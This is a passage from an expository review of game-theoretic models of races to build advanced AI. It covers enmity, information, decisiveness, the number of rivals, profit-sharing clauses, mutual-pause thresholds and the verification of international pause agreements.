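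Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are level have a reason to undercut each other on safety, but a team without this information can't tell if it is in either position. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on µ as well as on enmity (e). When µ is 5 and e is 1, two teams face a risk of about 5% with private information and 19% with public information. Private information is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities grows. The top two teams are still close fairly often, and that is enough to make public information dangerous.

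These results describe a race in which each team chooses once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model is static, so a team cannot respond when it sees a rival slow down, as it could in a model of timing.

### What enmity measures

Enmity is the winner's advantage divided by the difference between the payoffs from a safe win and a catastrophe. It equals (W − L)/(W + D), where W is the payoff from a safe win, L is the payoff from a rival's safe win, and −D is the payoff from a shared catastrophe.

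So e can be less than 1 even when the winner takes the whole prize. If W and D are both 10 and L is 0, e is 0.5. With two teams and public information, the risk is then 42%, compared with 67% when e is 1. Using e = 1 to model a race that could kill everyone, including the winner, therefore probably overstates how reckless rational teams would be.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's victory. Some governments might talk that way about an enemy, but a disaster would harm them too, so they would have to see the enemy's victory as worse than their own ruin.

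Lowering enmity always reduces the risk in the model, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. But some risk can remain even when enmity is almost gone. With two teams, private information and µ at 1, the probability of disaster is still about 33% as e approaches 0. A strong team that insisted on total safety would lose to a weaker and more careless one, and would then suffer from that team's disaster. Since neither team knows how careful it can be and still win, each stays just careless enough to keep more careless rivals from winning.

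### How decisive is a lead?

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states whose chances of winning depend on the size of the lead. A state ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where exp is the exponential function and m is the race's "decisiveness". When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the results match the Armstrong model's.

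A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, a 77% chance when m is 6 and a 98% chance when m is 20. If two states know they are exactly level, a state that cuts safety by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and each extra win is worth se. The added risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it already had an even chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal at s = 2/(me), so the probability of disaster is 1 − 2/(me), or zero if me is below 2.

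| Decisiveness (m), with e = 0.9 | Safety each state chooses | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 89% |

The prize and the enmity are the same in every row, so only decisiveness explains the difference in risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with decisiveness when states have private information or none, unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero.

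Decisiveness, m, also determines when openness helps. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, where e is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. Openness can reveal that two states are far apart in capability, so they compete less, or that they are close, so they compete harder. When m is high, a state that knows it is level with its rival has a strong reason to cut safety. As m falls, level states raise their safety quickly, because a small cut no longer gives them much advantage. States that don't know their rivals' capability adjust more slowly. Having no information is at least as safe as having private information for any m.

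A disclosure policy could therefore backfire in a decisive race and help in a less decisive one, but nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and low when researchers must still search for an idea that works. On this view, m would be high if superintelligence required only larger versions of known systems, but if it required a new discovery, m would be low and an early lead would be worth less.

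Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear programme (low risk) | Race for intercontinental missiles (high risk) |
| **Public information** | Space race (high risk) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build missiles, then discovered in 1961 that it had about 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, the Soviet Union showed its progress openly by launching Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months.

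The cases illustrate the theory but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked one example for each combination, and the examples mostly show how hard states competed rather than how many precautions they skipped. A large arsenal of missiles can be dangerous even if its builders took every precaution. Their account of the atomic bomb has the same problem. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and had less patience for safety concerns. That fits a rise in decisiveness, but the country's entry into the war could also explain it.

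A lagging country's behavior depends on more than how decisive winning would be. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe, portrays the laggard as more cautious. When hostility between the two sides is moderate, or the trailing country has little capability, that country deploys a risky technology only if it has drawn level with its rival.

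The danger grows if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by making overall safety a weighted average of the safety levels the two states choose. A state that takes more care still accepts the full reduction in its chance of winning, but it provides only part of the overall safety. In the highly decisive limit, with full enmity, no information and µ at 1, giving the two states equal weight cuts the safety each chooses from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 75%.

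### When the risk-taker pays for the accident

A company that skips safety tests might bring ruin mainly on itself, through a failed product or a lost market. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with this kind of risk. Teams advance in rounds, earn a little in each and compete for a large final prize. A team that skips precautions avoids their cost and moves v times as fast, but has a probability r of a setback that wipes out its earnings. A team that skips them only half the time faces half that risk.

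When the final prize far outweighs the earnings along the way, two safe teams share it equally. A lone unsafe team beats a safe rival and takes all of it, unless it has a setback. Two unsafe teams share the prize but reach it sooner. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so reaching the same prize v times as fast is worth v times as much. Setting v at 1.5, and the payoff to each of two safe teams at 1, gives these results:

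| Risk of setback (r) | Unsafe team against a safe one | Each of two unsafe teams | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Both gain if both skip precautions |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | Stag hunt in which unsafe play tends to spread |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | Stag hunt in which safe play tends to spread |

A safe team that faces an unsafe rival gets almost nothing in every row.

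Han and colleagues simulate a population in which players copy strategies that have done well, with occasional errors, rather than assuming that teams calculate an equilibrium. Safety is better for everyone when r is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% in this example. But safe play is more likely than unsafe play to take over the population only when r is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. Between these values lies a "dilemma zone", in which teams drift into unsafe play although all would do better with safety. From 33% to 67%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and teams need outside enforcement. From 67% to 78%, it is a stag hunt, and reliable assurance that the rival is being careful could be enough.

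Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk of an accident, r, is below 33%, because everyone gains from reaching the prize sooner. This conclusion depends on their assumption that a prize is worth more if it arrives earlier. If its value didn't depend on timing, two unsafe teams would each get 1 − r and two safe teams would each get 1, so universal safety would be better at any level of risk. The conclusion also requires that the losses from an accident not exceed the race's winnings. They report that their results for a short race stay the same when the setback also hits the other team. A safe team that has lost such a race has little left to lose, so sharing the setback hardly affects its payoff. This reasoning doesn't cover an accident that kills people outside the race.

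In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the final prize, and safe teams do well even at a 60% risk of setback, provided that unsafe teams run some risk of being caught. A strategy of starting safely and then copying the rival's last move also helps discourage unsafe play. Han and colleagues also find cases in which teams are too careful. In their example, playing safely halves a team's earnings in a round. If unsafe teams were never caught, teams would therefore earn more by all playing unsafely whenever the risk of setback was below 50%. A belief that the decisive prize is close can thus make a race more dangerous even if the technology is no riskier.

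*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised a participant's private risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

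Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions held. Participants did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a further analysis of 338 participants, a rival's unsafe choice in one round raised the odds that a participant would choose unsafely in the next by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less robust. Being ahead reduced unsafe play only after both sides had played safe, and this effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

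These patterns suggest that people in a race respond more to each other than to the size of the danger. But the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. Many people in the experiment were reckless, but every group faced the same prize and the same competition, so the experiment cannot show that a winner-take-all prize makes people reckless.

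### More rivals

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. In the Armstrong model, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% when enmity is 1, µ is 1 and nobody has any information. Each team has a smaller chance of winning, so it loses less by making its own AI riskier. In Han and colleagues' short race, a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins. As the group grows, the dilemma zone expands until there is no level of risk at which safe play is likely to prevail without help.

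*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some of them from safety to speed, which raises the probability of doom. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models pace with a shared hazard, and gives an illustrative risk of 53% for two companies, 75% for three and 81% for four.

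As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk in the Armstrong model. With private information, e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the risk is about 3% for two teams but only 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. Breaking up a leading project to exploit this effect would be a gamble because, as Armstrong and colleagues note, the new teams would also have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

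Some potential rivals may never enter. In an all-pay contest for AGI, every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each unit of investment costs k, and a team that invests x against a rival's y wins with probability ax/(b + x + y), where a is the best chance of success that the team's technology allows and b measures how difficult the research is. If a team wants above all to win but will not enter a race in which it expects to lose money, it will invest until its expected winnings equal its costs, which happens when x = a/k − b − y.

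The team with the higher value of a/k − b invests up to that limit, and the other stays out. For example, if k is 0.5 and b is 0.1 for both teams, and a is 0.5 for the stronger team and 0.4 for the weaker one, their limits are 0.9 and 0.7. The stronger team invests 0.9 and has a 45% chance of success, and the weaker team would lose money by investing anything. If the stronger team cared about profit instead, it would invest only 0.16. The weaker team would then invest 0.54 and be more likely to win, with a 27% chance against the stronger team's 10%.

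A second prize for an advanced but non-dominant AI makes teams invest more, because even partial success earns something. If such a prize were worth 0.2 and the stronger team's technology gave it at most a 50% chance of winning it, the most that team would invest would rise from 0.9 to 1.1. A tax on the winner makes teams invest less. A 50% tax cuts the investment from 0.9 to 0.4, but the chance that the team builds AGI falls only from 45% to 40%, because the first units of investment raise that chance the most. A 90% tax removes the reason to invest at all. Teams in this model don't choose how safe to be, so lower investment does not necessarily mean less danger. A government could add an incentive for safety by taxing unsafe systems more heavily, if it could measure how safe they were, but it could not impose such a tax on a rival country.

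The models' predictions depend on different assumptions:

| Model | What increases risk or effort | What extra rivals do | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | High enmity, and a large reward for cutting corners | Usually increase the risk | The highest score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | A small lead that nearly guarantees victory | Not studied in detail, as the race has two states | Luck matters less as decisiveness rises |
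| Han and colleagues (short race) | A large gain in speed from skipping precautions | Widen the dilemma zone | An accident costs only the race's winnings |
| All-pay contest | A larger first or second prize | Weaker rivals stay out | Teams want to win and must expect to break even |

### Sharing the prize

If rivals cut corners because second place is worth so little, they might agree to make it worth more. One way is a windfall clause, in which an AI developer promises, before anyone knows who will win, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise costs little at the time because each developer thinks it will probably never have to pay.

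If the loser gets nothing, enmity (e) is 1. If the winner instead agrees to give the loser a share q of the prize, the winner keeps 1 − q and enmity falls to 1 − q/(1 − q). With two teams, public information and µ at 1, giving the loser a fifth of the prize lowers e to 0.75 and the risk from 67% to 56%. Giving a third lowers e to 0.5 and the risk to 42%, and an equal split lowers both to 0. With private information, even an equal split lowers the risk only from 67% to 33%.

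In this model, who receives the money matters more than how much the winner gives up. If the winner gave a third of the prize to people outside the race, its success would be worth less, but it would also have less to lose by cutting corners. Enmity would still be 1, and the teams would behave exactly as before. If the rival received a tenth of that donation, enmity would fall only to 0.95. A clause that benefits humanity as a whole may be desirable because it is fairer, but it would do little to slow this kind of race unless the rivals were among the main beneficiaries. In the all-pay contest, by contrast, any promise that makes winning less profitable reduces investment, whoever gets the money, because teams compare the prize with the cost of research. A payment to every loser could also attract new teams, an effect the Armstrong model leaves out by fixing the number of teams in advance.

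A promise to share the profits reduces only the part of enmity that comes from money. A government that fears a rival's political system, or expects to lose its independence, may not feel much safer. It would also have to trust the winner to pay. A court can enforce a company's promise as long as the company remains weaker than the state, but no court could enforce the promise of a country with a decisive strategic advantage. The promise is therefore least credible when it would matter most, unless the rivals give each other something before the race ends, such as shares in the leading projects or joint control over the computers that run them.

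## What changes when winning can mean catastrophe for everyone?

Rivals in the Armstrong model usually cut their precautions, although they would all do better if nobody did. In three models from 2025 and 2026, mutual restraint between two countries becomes a stable outcome once the shared danger exceeds a certain level. That level differs among the models, partly because restraint means racing carefully in two of them and not racing at all in the third.

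### Careful or accelerated development

Abraham and colleagues model two identical countries that each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that spends less on reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same programme, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is below 50%. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

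Suppose the rival is careful. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Coming first instead of second is worth A − B, and accelerating has a cost of c, so accelerating is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear the cost c whatever the first country does. The first country's choice then affects only its own gain, so it accelerates too, however large c is.

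When (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, accelerating is the best reply to either choice, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, both mutual care and mutual acceleration are equilibria. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs have the structure of a stag hunt.

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the switch comes at c = 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. These are one country's expected payoffs on either side of it:

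| | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| It is careful and its rival accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

A cost of 1.6 could represent a 10% chance of losing 16. The switch comes at a lower cost if second place is worth more or if cutting corners gains less speed. Raising B from 2 to 6 lowers that cost to 0.8, and raising x from 0.3 to 0.45 instead lowers it to 0.4.

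Even above the switch, being careful gives a country a higher expected payoff only if it believes the probability that its rival will be careful is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the example, this threshold is 53% when c is 3 and 16% when c is 10.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race that runs in rounds. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability, and until then the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. If each country sticks to one programme throughout, careful development can be stable even when c is below 1.6, provided that it earns more than accelerating would before AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, an average of nine rounds pass before it arrives. If c is 1, mutual care is then stable when a careful country earns at least 0.07 more per round than it would by accelerating alone.

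Interim returns can also discourage restraint, because a company that develops faster may sell better products. When c is 3, mutual care breaks down if accelerating alone earns about 0.16 more per round.

Less danger is enough to deter countries from accelerating when they can respond to each other. Suppose both are careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, which game theorists call a grim trigger. The country that accelerates first has a better chance of winning only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but the extra danger lasts until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same whatever either country does, the switch falls from 1.6 to 0.16 when the rival responds after one round, and to 0.66 when the rival takes five rounds to notice.

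The repeated model leaves out an important effect of acceleration, which is that it can make AGI arrive sooner. In the model, acceleration changes which country is likely to develop AGI first but not when AGI arrives.

### Building or not building

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published in August 2026, answers Hunter Ash's argument that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. Ash pointed out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and the threat of retaliation discourages their use. Ash thought that building a superintelligence and "firing" it would be the same act, so a country that had held back could not retaliate against one that had already won. On this view, a pause makes sense only to someone who puts the risk of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

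The post replies that the danger from a country's own AI can deter it from building. A mutual pause is worth 0 to each country, and building alone is worth (1 − p)W − pD, where p is the probability of catastrophe, W the value of a safe win and D the harm from catastrophe. Building alone is worse than pausing when the expected harm, pD, is greater than the expected gain, (1 − p)W, which happens when p is greater than W/(W + D).

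The switch comes at a risk of 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if W and D were equal. The post describes a ratio of nine as conservative, but the ratio depends on how a country values survival, power and prosperity.

The loser's payoff, L, does not appear in the formula because nobody wins or loses when both countries pause. If the two countries agree on p, W and D, they therefore have the same threshold, even if one fears defeat more than the other.

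L matters when a country doubts that its rival will pause. If the rival builds, building too gives each country an even chance of winning and raises the first country's expected payoff by (1 − p)(W − L)/2. That amount is positive whenever winning is better than losing and catastrophe is not certain, so under those conditions a country does better to build if its rival builds.

The post does not calculate how much trust a pause requires, but its payoffs imply an answer. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing pays if

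q[pD − (1 − p)W] > (1 − q)(1 − p)(W − L)/2.

The left side is the loss a country avoids by not building alone, and the right side is what it gives up by pausing while its rival builds. If W is 1, D is 9 and p is 20%, the loss from building alone is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. When L is −1, a country gives up 0.8 by pausing while its rival builds, so to prefer pausing it must be more than 0.8/1.8, or 44%, confident that its rival will pause too. When L is −3, it gives up 1.6, and the confidence required rises to 62%.

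The same calculation gives these levels of trust at other risks:

| Probability of catastrophe (p) | L = 0 | L = −1 | L = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 69% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| 40% | 9% | 17% | 29% |

The worse it is to lose, the harder it is to start a pause, but neither side gains a reason to break a pause that both trust. The trust each side needs also depends on its chance of winning a race. With p at 20% and L at −1, a country that would win 70% of the time needs to be 53% confident that its rival will pause, while the rival needs to be only 32% confident. The favourite needs more confidence because it gives up more by staying out of a race it would probably win.

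If the benefits of a safe win spread, two countries may both prefer a race when the risk of catastrophe, p, is low. With the loser's payoff, L, at 0.5, each country expects a positive payoff if both race and p is below 7.7%, so neither wants a pause. They face a prisoner's dilemma only when p is between 7.7% and 10%. When the post sets L at −1, the prisoner's dilemma covers every risk from just above zero to 10%.

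Katzke and Futerman had also described the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma. An earlier article in TIME made a similar case without a formal model, arguing that rivals can talk, make commitments and check whether others keep them. It added that researchers and investors may care much more than the public does about which company wins. In the post's terms, W may be large for them and small for almost everyone else.

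### Four strategic worlds

Roussel and colleagues also compare racing with pausing, but in their model a pause still ends with a safe winner. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − g, and catastrophe −D (−C in their notation), where g is the winner's advantage. Only a winner that raced can cause catastrophe, and it does so with a probability of 15%.

The results fall into four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** mutual racing is the only stable outcome.
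- **Trust:** mutual racing and a mutual pause are both stable.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, but the laggard races.
- **Safe Harmony:** a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

For two equally capable countries, the boundary between Preemption and Trust is where the expected gain from racing against a paused rival equals the expected loss. When technological uncertainty is low, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. If the winner takes all (g = 1), those extra 32 percentage points are worth 0.32. But racing also creates a 12% chance (15% of 82%) of turning a safe win into a catastrophe, which lowers the payoff by 1 + D. The expected gain and loss are equal when D is about 1.59.

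A mutual pause can therefore be stable even in a winner-take-all race if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30% of the gain (g = 0.7), the threshold falls to 0.81 times.

Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only when the danger is much greater. For equal countries, D must be above 8.86 with g at 1, or above 5.91 with g at 0.7. Greater technological uncertainty lowers both thresholds because racing does less to secure a win. Doubling the uncertainty, with g at 1, lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16.

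The formulas in the appendix also show what happens when one country leads. With g at 1 and low uncertainty, the worlds cover these ranges of D:

| Leader's chance of winning if both race or both pause | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | None | Above 8.86 |
| 75% | Below 2.88 | 2.88 to 3.93 | None | Above 3.93 |
| 90% | Below 0.97 | None | 0.97 to 3.66 | Above 3.66 |

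A moderate lead makes a mutual pause harder to reach, because the laggard is likely to lose unless it takes risks. With a larger lead, the leader can pause whatever the laggard does. In the Subversion world in the bottom row, the laggard races and wins about a third of the time, which leaves a 5% chance of catastrophe. Trust cannot solve this, because the laggard races even though it knows the leader has paused.

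The threshold of 1.59 is much lower than the one in the post. Under the post's formula, a pause can be stable at a 15% risk only if D is at least 5.7 times W. A country that pauses in that model gives up any chance of a safe win, but in Roussel and colleagues' model it keeps half of its chance if its rival pauses too. Their threshold would be higher if careful development left some risk.

### When one side's restraint makes the world safer

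In the RAND model and the post, a country never holds back while its rival races, however great the danger. Roussel and colleagues find that it will if the danger is great enough. The results differ because the models differ in how much risk one country can remove by itself.

One country's restraint alone can't reduce the risk in the RAND model, because acceleration by either country brings on the full harm. The same is true in the post, where the risk is p whether one country builds or both do. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful country still has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable rival that races. If it wins, its AI is safe, so its restraint lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%.

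In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) examines this assumption with a two-player game. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement, the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. Starting it brings that player a benefit of 1 and the other player nothing, but it does expected damage of r to both.

If the risks add up, starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the other player does. A player should therefore start if r is below 1 and refrain if it is above 1, whether or not they trust the other player. When r is between 0.5 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.75, for example, each player gets −0.5 if both start and 0 if neither does.

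At the other extreme, a second process adds no danger. This would be true if such processes either always ended in disaster or never did, and nobody knew which. With r at 1.5, the game is then a stag hunt. A player who starts gets −0.5 whatever the other does, while a player who refrains gets 0 if the other also refrains and −1.5 if the other starts.

Conitzer compares the second case to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If either lights candles, the house could burn down, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in this situation, but suggests they might drift into it. Perhaps both neighbours used to light tiny, harmless candles, and each still expects the other to light candles now that only large ones are available. AI companies may likewise expect each other to press ahead because they all did when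 the technology was less dangerous.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, as Conitzer says. If r is 1.5, the game remains a stag hunt until the second process adds two-thirds as much danger as the first. Beyond that point, a player does best to refrain even if the other has started.

A similar change can alter the game in the post's example. Suppose that each country's AI has a separate 20% chance of failing and that either failure would be catastrophic. The total risk is 20% if one country builds and 36% if both do. With L at −1, a country whose rival builds gets −2.6 by pausing and −3.24 by building, so pausing is best whatever the rival does. With L at −3, that country gets −4.2 by pausing and −3.88 by building, so the game is a stag hunt again.

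The case for restraint by one country alone depends on the source of the danger. Different developers' risks overlap if they come from a shared unknown, such as whether any available method can control a superintelligence, or if the first superintelligence can prevent any later one, as the post assumes. The risks add up if they come from each developer's own mistakes.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar range of outcomes when two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. Of racing and pacing, only racing is a stable outcome when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are in between. In the pacing strategy, a leader that has gone too far stops until safety research or its rival catches up.

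Two firms that are level with safety research do better by pacing than by racing if the hazard from racing exceeds the extra profit growth. If their profits would grow by 10% a year at full speed and safety research moves at half that speed, pacing gives up 5 percentage points of annual growth. Pacing is then better for both firms if racing carries a hazard equivalent to more than 5% a year. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but does not by itself rule out a race.

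### How inspection makes restraint stable

Inspectors in a stag hunt only have to reassure each side that the other is complying, while in a prisoner's dilemma they also have to catch cheating early enough for the rival to respond.

Aschenbrenner doubts that they could. He argues that a country could too easily break out of a treaty by starting an intelligence explosion and gaining a decisive advantage.

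Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a prisoner's dilemma to calculate how much monitoring would deter countries from cheating on a mutual pause. In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival does not answer, and 1 from an open race. If the rival discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own programme and the cheating country gets 1. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it has no expected benefit once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

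Inspectors can therefore discourage cheating without being certain to catch it. But if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which at Gan's assumed price would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

A pause also becomes harder to monitor as it goes on. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so the same project would take 8.6 months if it began a year later and 5.7 months if it began two years later. Monitoring has to become more intensive because there is less time to respond. After about 19 months, the monitoring required is more than the countries are willing to accept.

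Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and inspectors can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts about 25 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The exact dates depend on payoffs and prices that Gan chose for illustration.

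More danger can make Gan's agreement less stable. The threat of a return to racing deters cheating, but racing also raises the risk of catastrophe. When Gan sets the risk from a race at 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than carry out its threat, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

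Slow detection can also prevent a pause from starting. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would each stop if the other did, but each learns of the other's decision only after a delay. A firm that stops first falls behind, and disaster remains possible until its rival finds out and stops too. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes a stable outcome.

Faster detection can make matters worse when each firm suspects that the other might never stop. A firm then loses little by waiting for proof, so neither wants to go first. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detection takes two periods on average, both firms stopping at once can be stable. If it takes 1.25 periods, they always race. If it takes less than about 0.83 periods, racing forever is no longer stable, because a firm that stops first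 can expect a willing rival to follow quickly. A 10% chance is enough to make stopping worthwhile only because the example makes racing extremely dangerous.

Existing inspection methods fall short of what these models require. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to verifying a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that the ones ready now would be of limited use. Limits based on computing power would also need constant revision, because developers can produce capable models with less of it than before. A hidden project might therefore become easier to run during a long pause, even without new chips.

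Nuclear weapons are easier to inspect than AI because inspectors can measure physical objects. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked identical but carried different warheads. A treaty banned only the SS-20. No comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

Some proposals avoid that problem by checking what computers are doing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), an inspector records a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre, and the operator later shows that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Inspectors could use this to show that a known data centre ran no secret project, but not to find a secret data centre.

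*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms, including some for finding covert projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that even with good technical methods, an agreement would still need rules defining what each party has promised and an institution to settle disputes and penalise violations.

Countries could develop verification methods before relying on them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds stricter limits later. It would also restrict research that could undermine verification. Tan warns that verification may slow a race during development but make the final stage, when one side is close enough to break out, less stable.

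### When governments disagree about the risk

In the three models, both countries have the same estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that governments could draw different conclusions from the same information.

One optimistic government could be enough to prevent a pause. In the post's example, with W at 1, L at −1 and D at 9, suppose one country puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 5%. The optimist expects to gain 0.5 by building alone, so it builds. The pessimist would prefer a mutual pause, but once the optimist builds, it expects −1.8 from building and −2.6 from staying out, so it builds too.

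The two countries could still reach an agreement despite this disagreement. Even the optimist expects to lose 0.45 in a mutual race, so it would rather both countries paused. By Gan's reasoning, a 53% chance of being discovered in time would be enough to stop the optimist from cheating. Alternatively, the pessimist could offer the optimist a concession worth more than 0.5, such as access to markets or technology, for as long as it complied. The pessimist would lose less this way than in a race, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the optimist was complying.

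Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a related disagreement between rivals over how much it costs to make AI safe. They assume that each player knows what the others believe. Real governments might not know this, and a government that wanted a larger concession could pretend to be less worried than it was.

Surveys of AI researchers don't settle how large the risk is. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Roussel and colleagues cite median estimates of around 5% for human extinction, while their own figure of 15% is meant to cover a wider set of catastrophes, such as permanent loss of control. If D is nine times W, a risk of 5% makes the post's game a prisoner's dilemma, and a risk of 15% makes it a stag hunt.

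According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, two company leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, have put the risk at or above that 10% threshold. Their estimates suggest that a pause could suit some developers, but they do not show what the American or Chinese government believes.

### When defeat seems as bad as ruin

A government might fear its rival so much that it regards defeat as no better than catastrophe, which corresponds to full enmity in the Armstrong model. In the post's model, this makes a pause harder to start but no less stable. With W at 1 and both L and −D at −9, the switch is still at a risk of 10%. If the risk is 20%, the government should pause once it is more than 80% confident that its rival will too.

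The result is different when a pause still ends with a winner. Roussel and colleagues never value a safe loss below zero, but their equations can be extended to a country that values it at −D. A mutual pause between equal rivals is then unstable at every level of danger. If both countries pause, each has a 50% chance of defeat. A country that races alone has an 18% chance of defeat and a 12% chance of catastrophe, so its chance of an outcome it considers ruinous falls from 50% to about 30%.

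The RAND model has the same weakness, because a careful race in that model also produces a loser. A government that fears defeat this much could reasonably refuse an agreement to build superintelligence carefully but accept a ban on building it, if inspectors could convince it that its rival was complying.

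## How should a country weigh outcomes that run from extinction to abundance?

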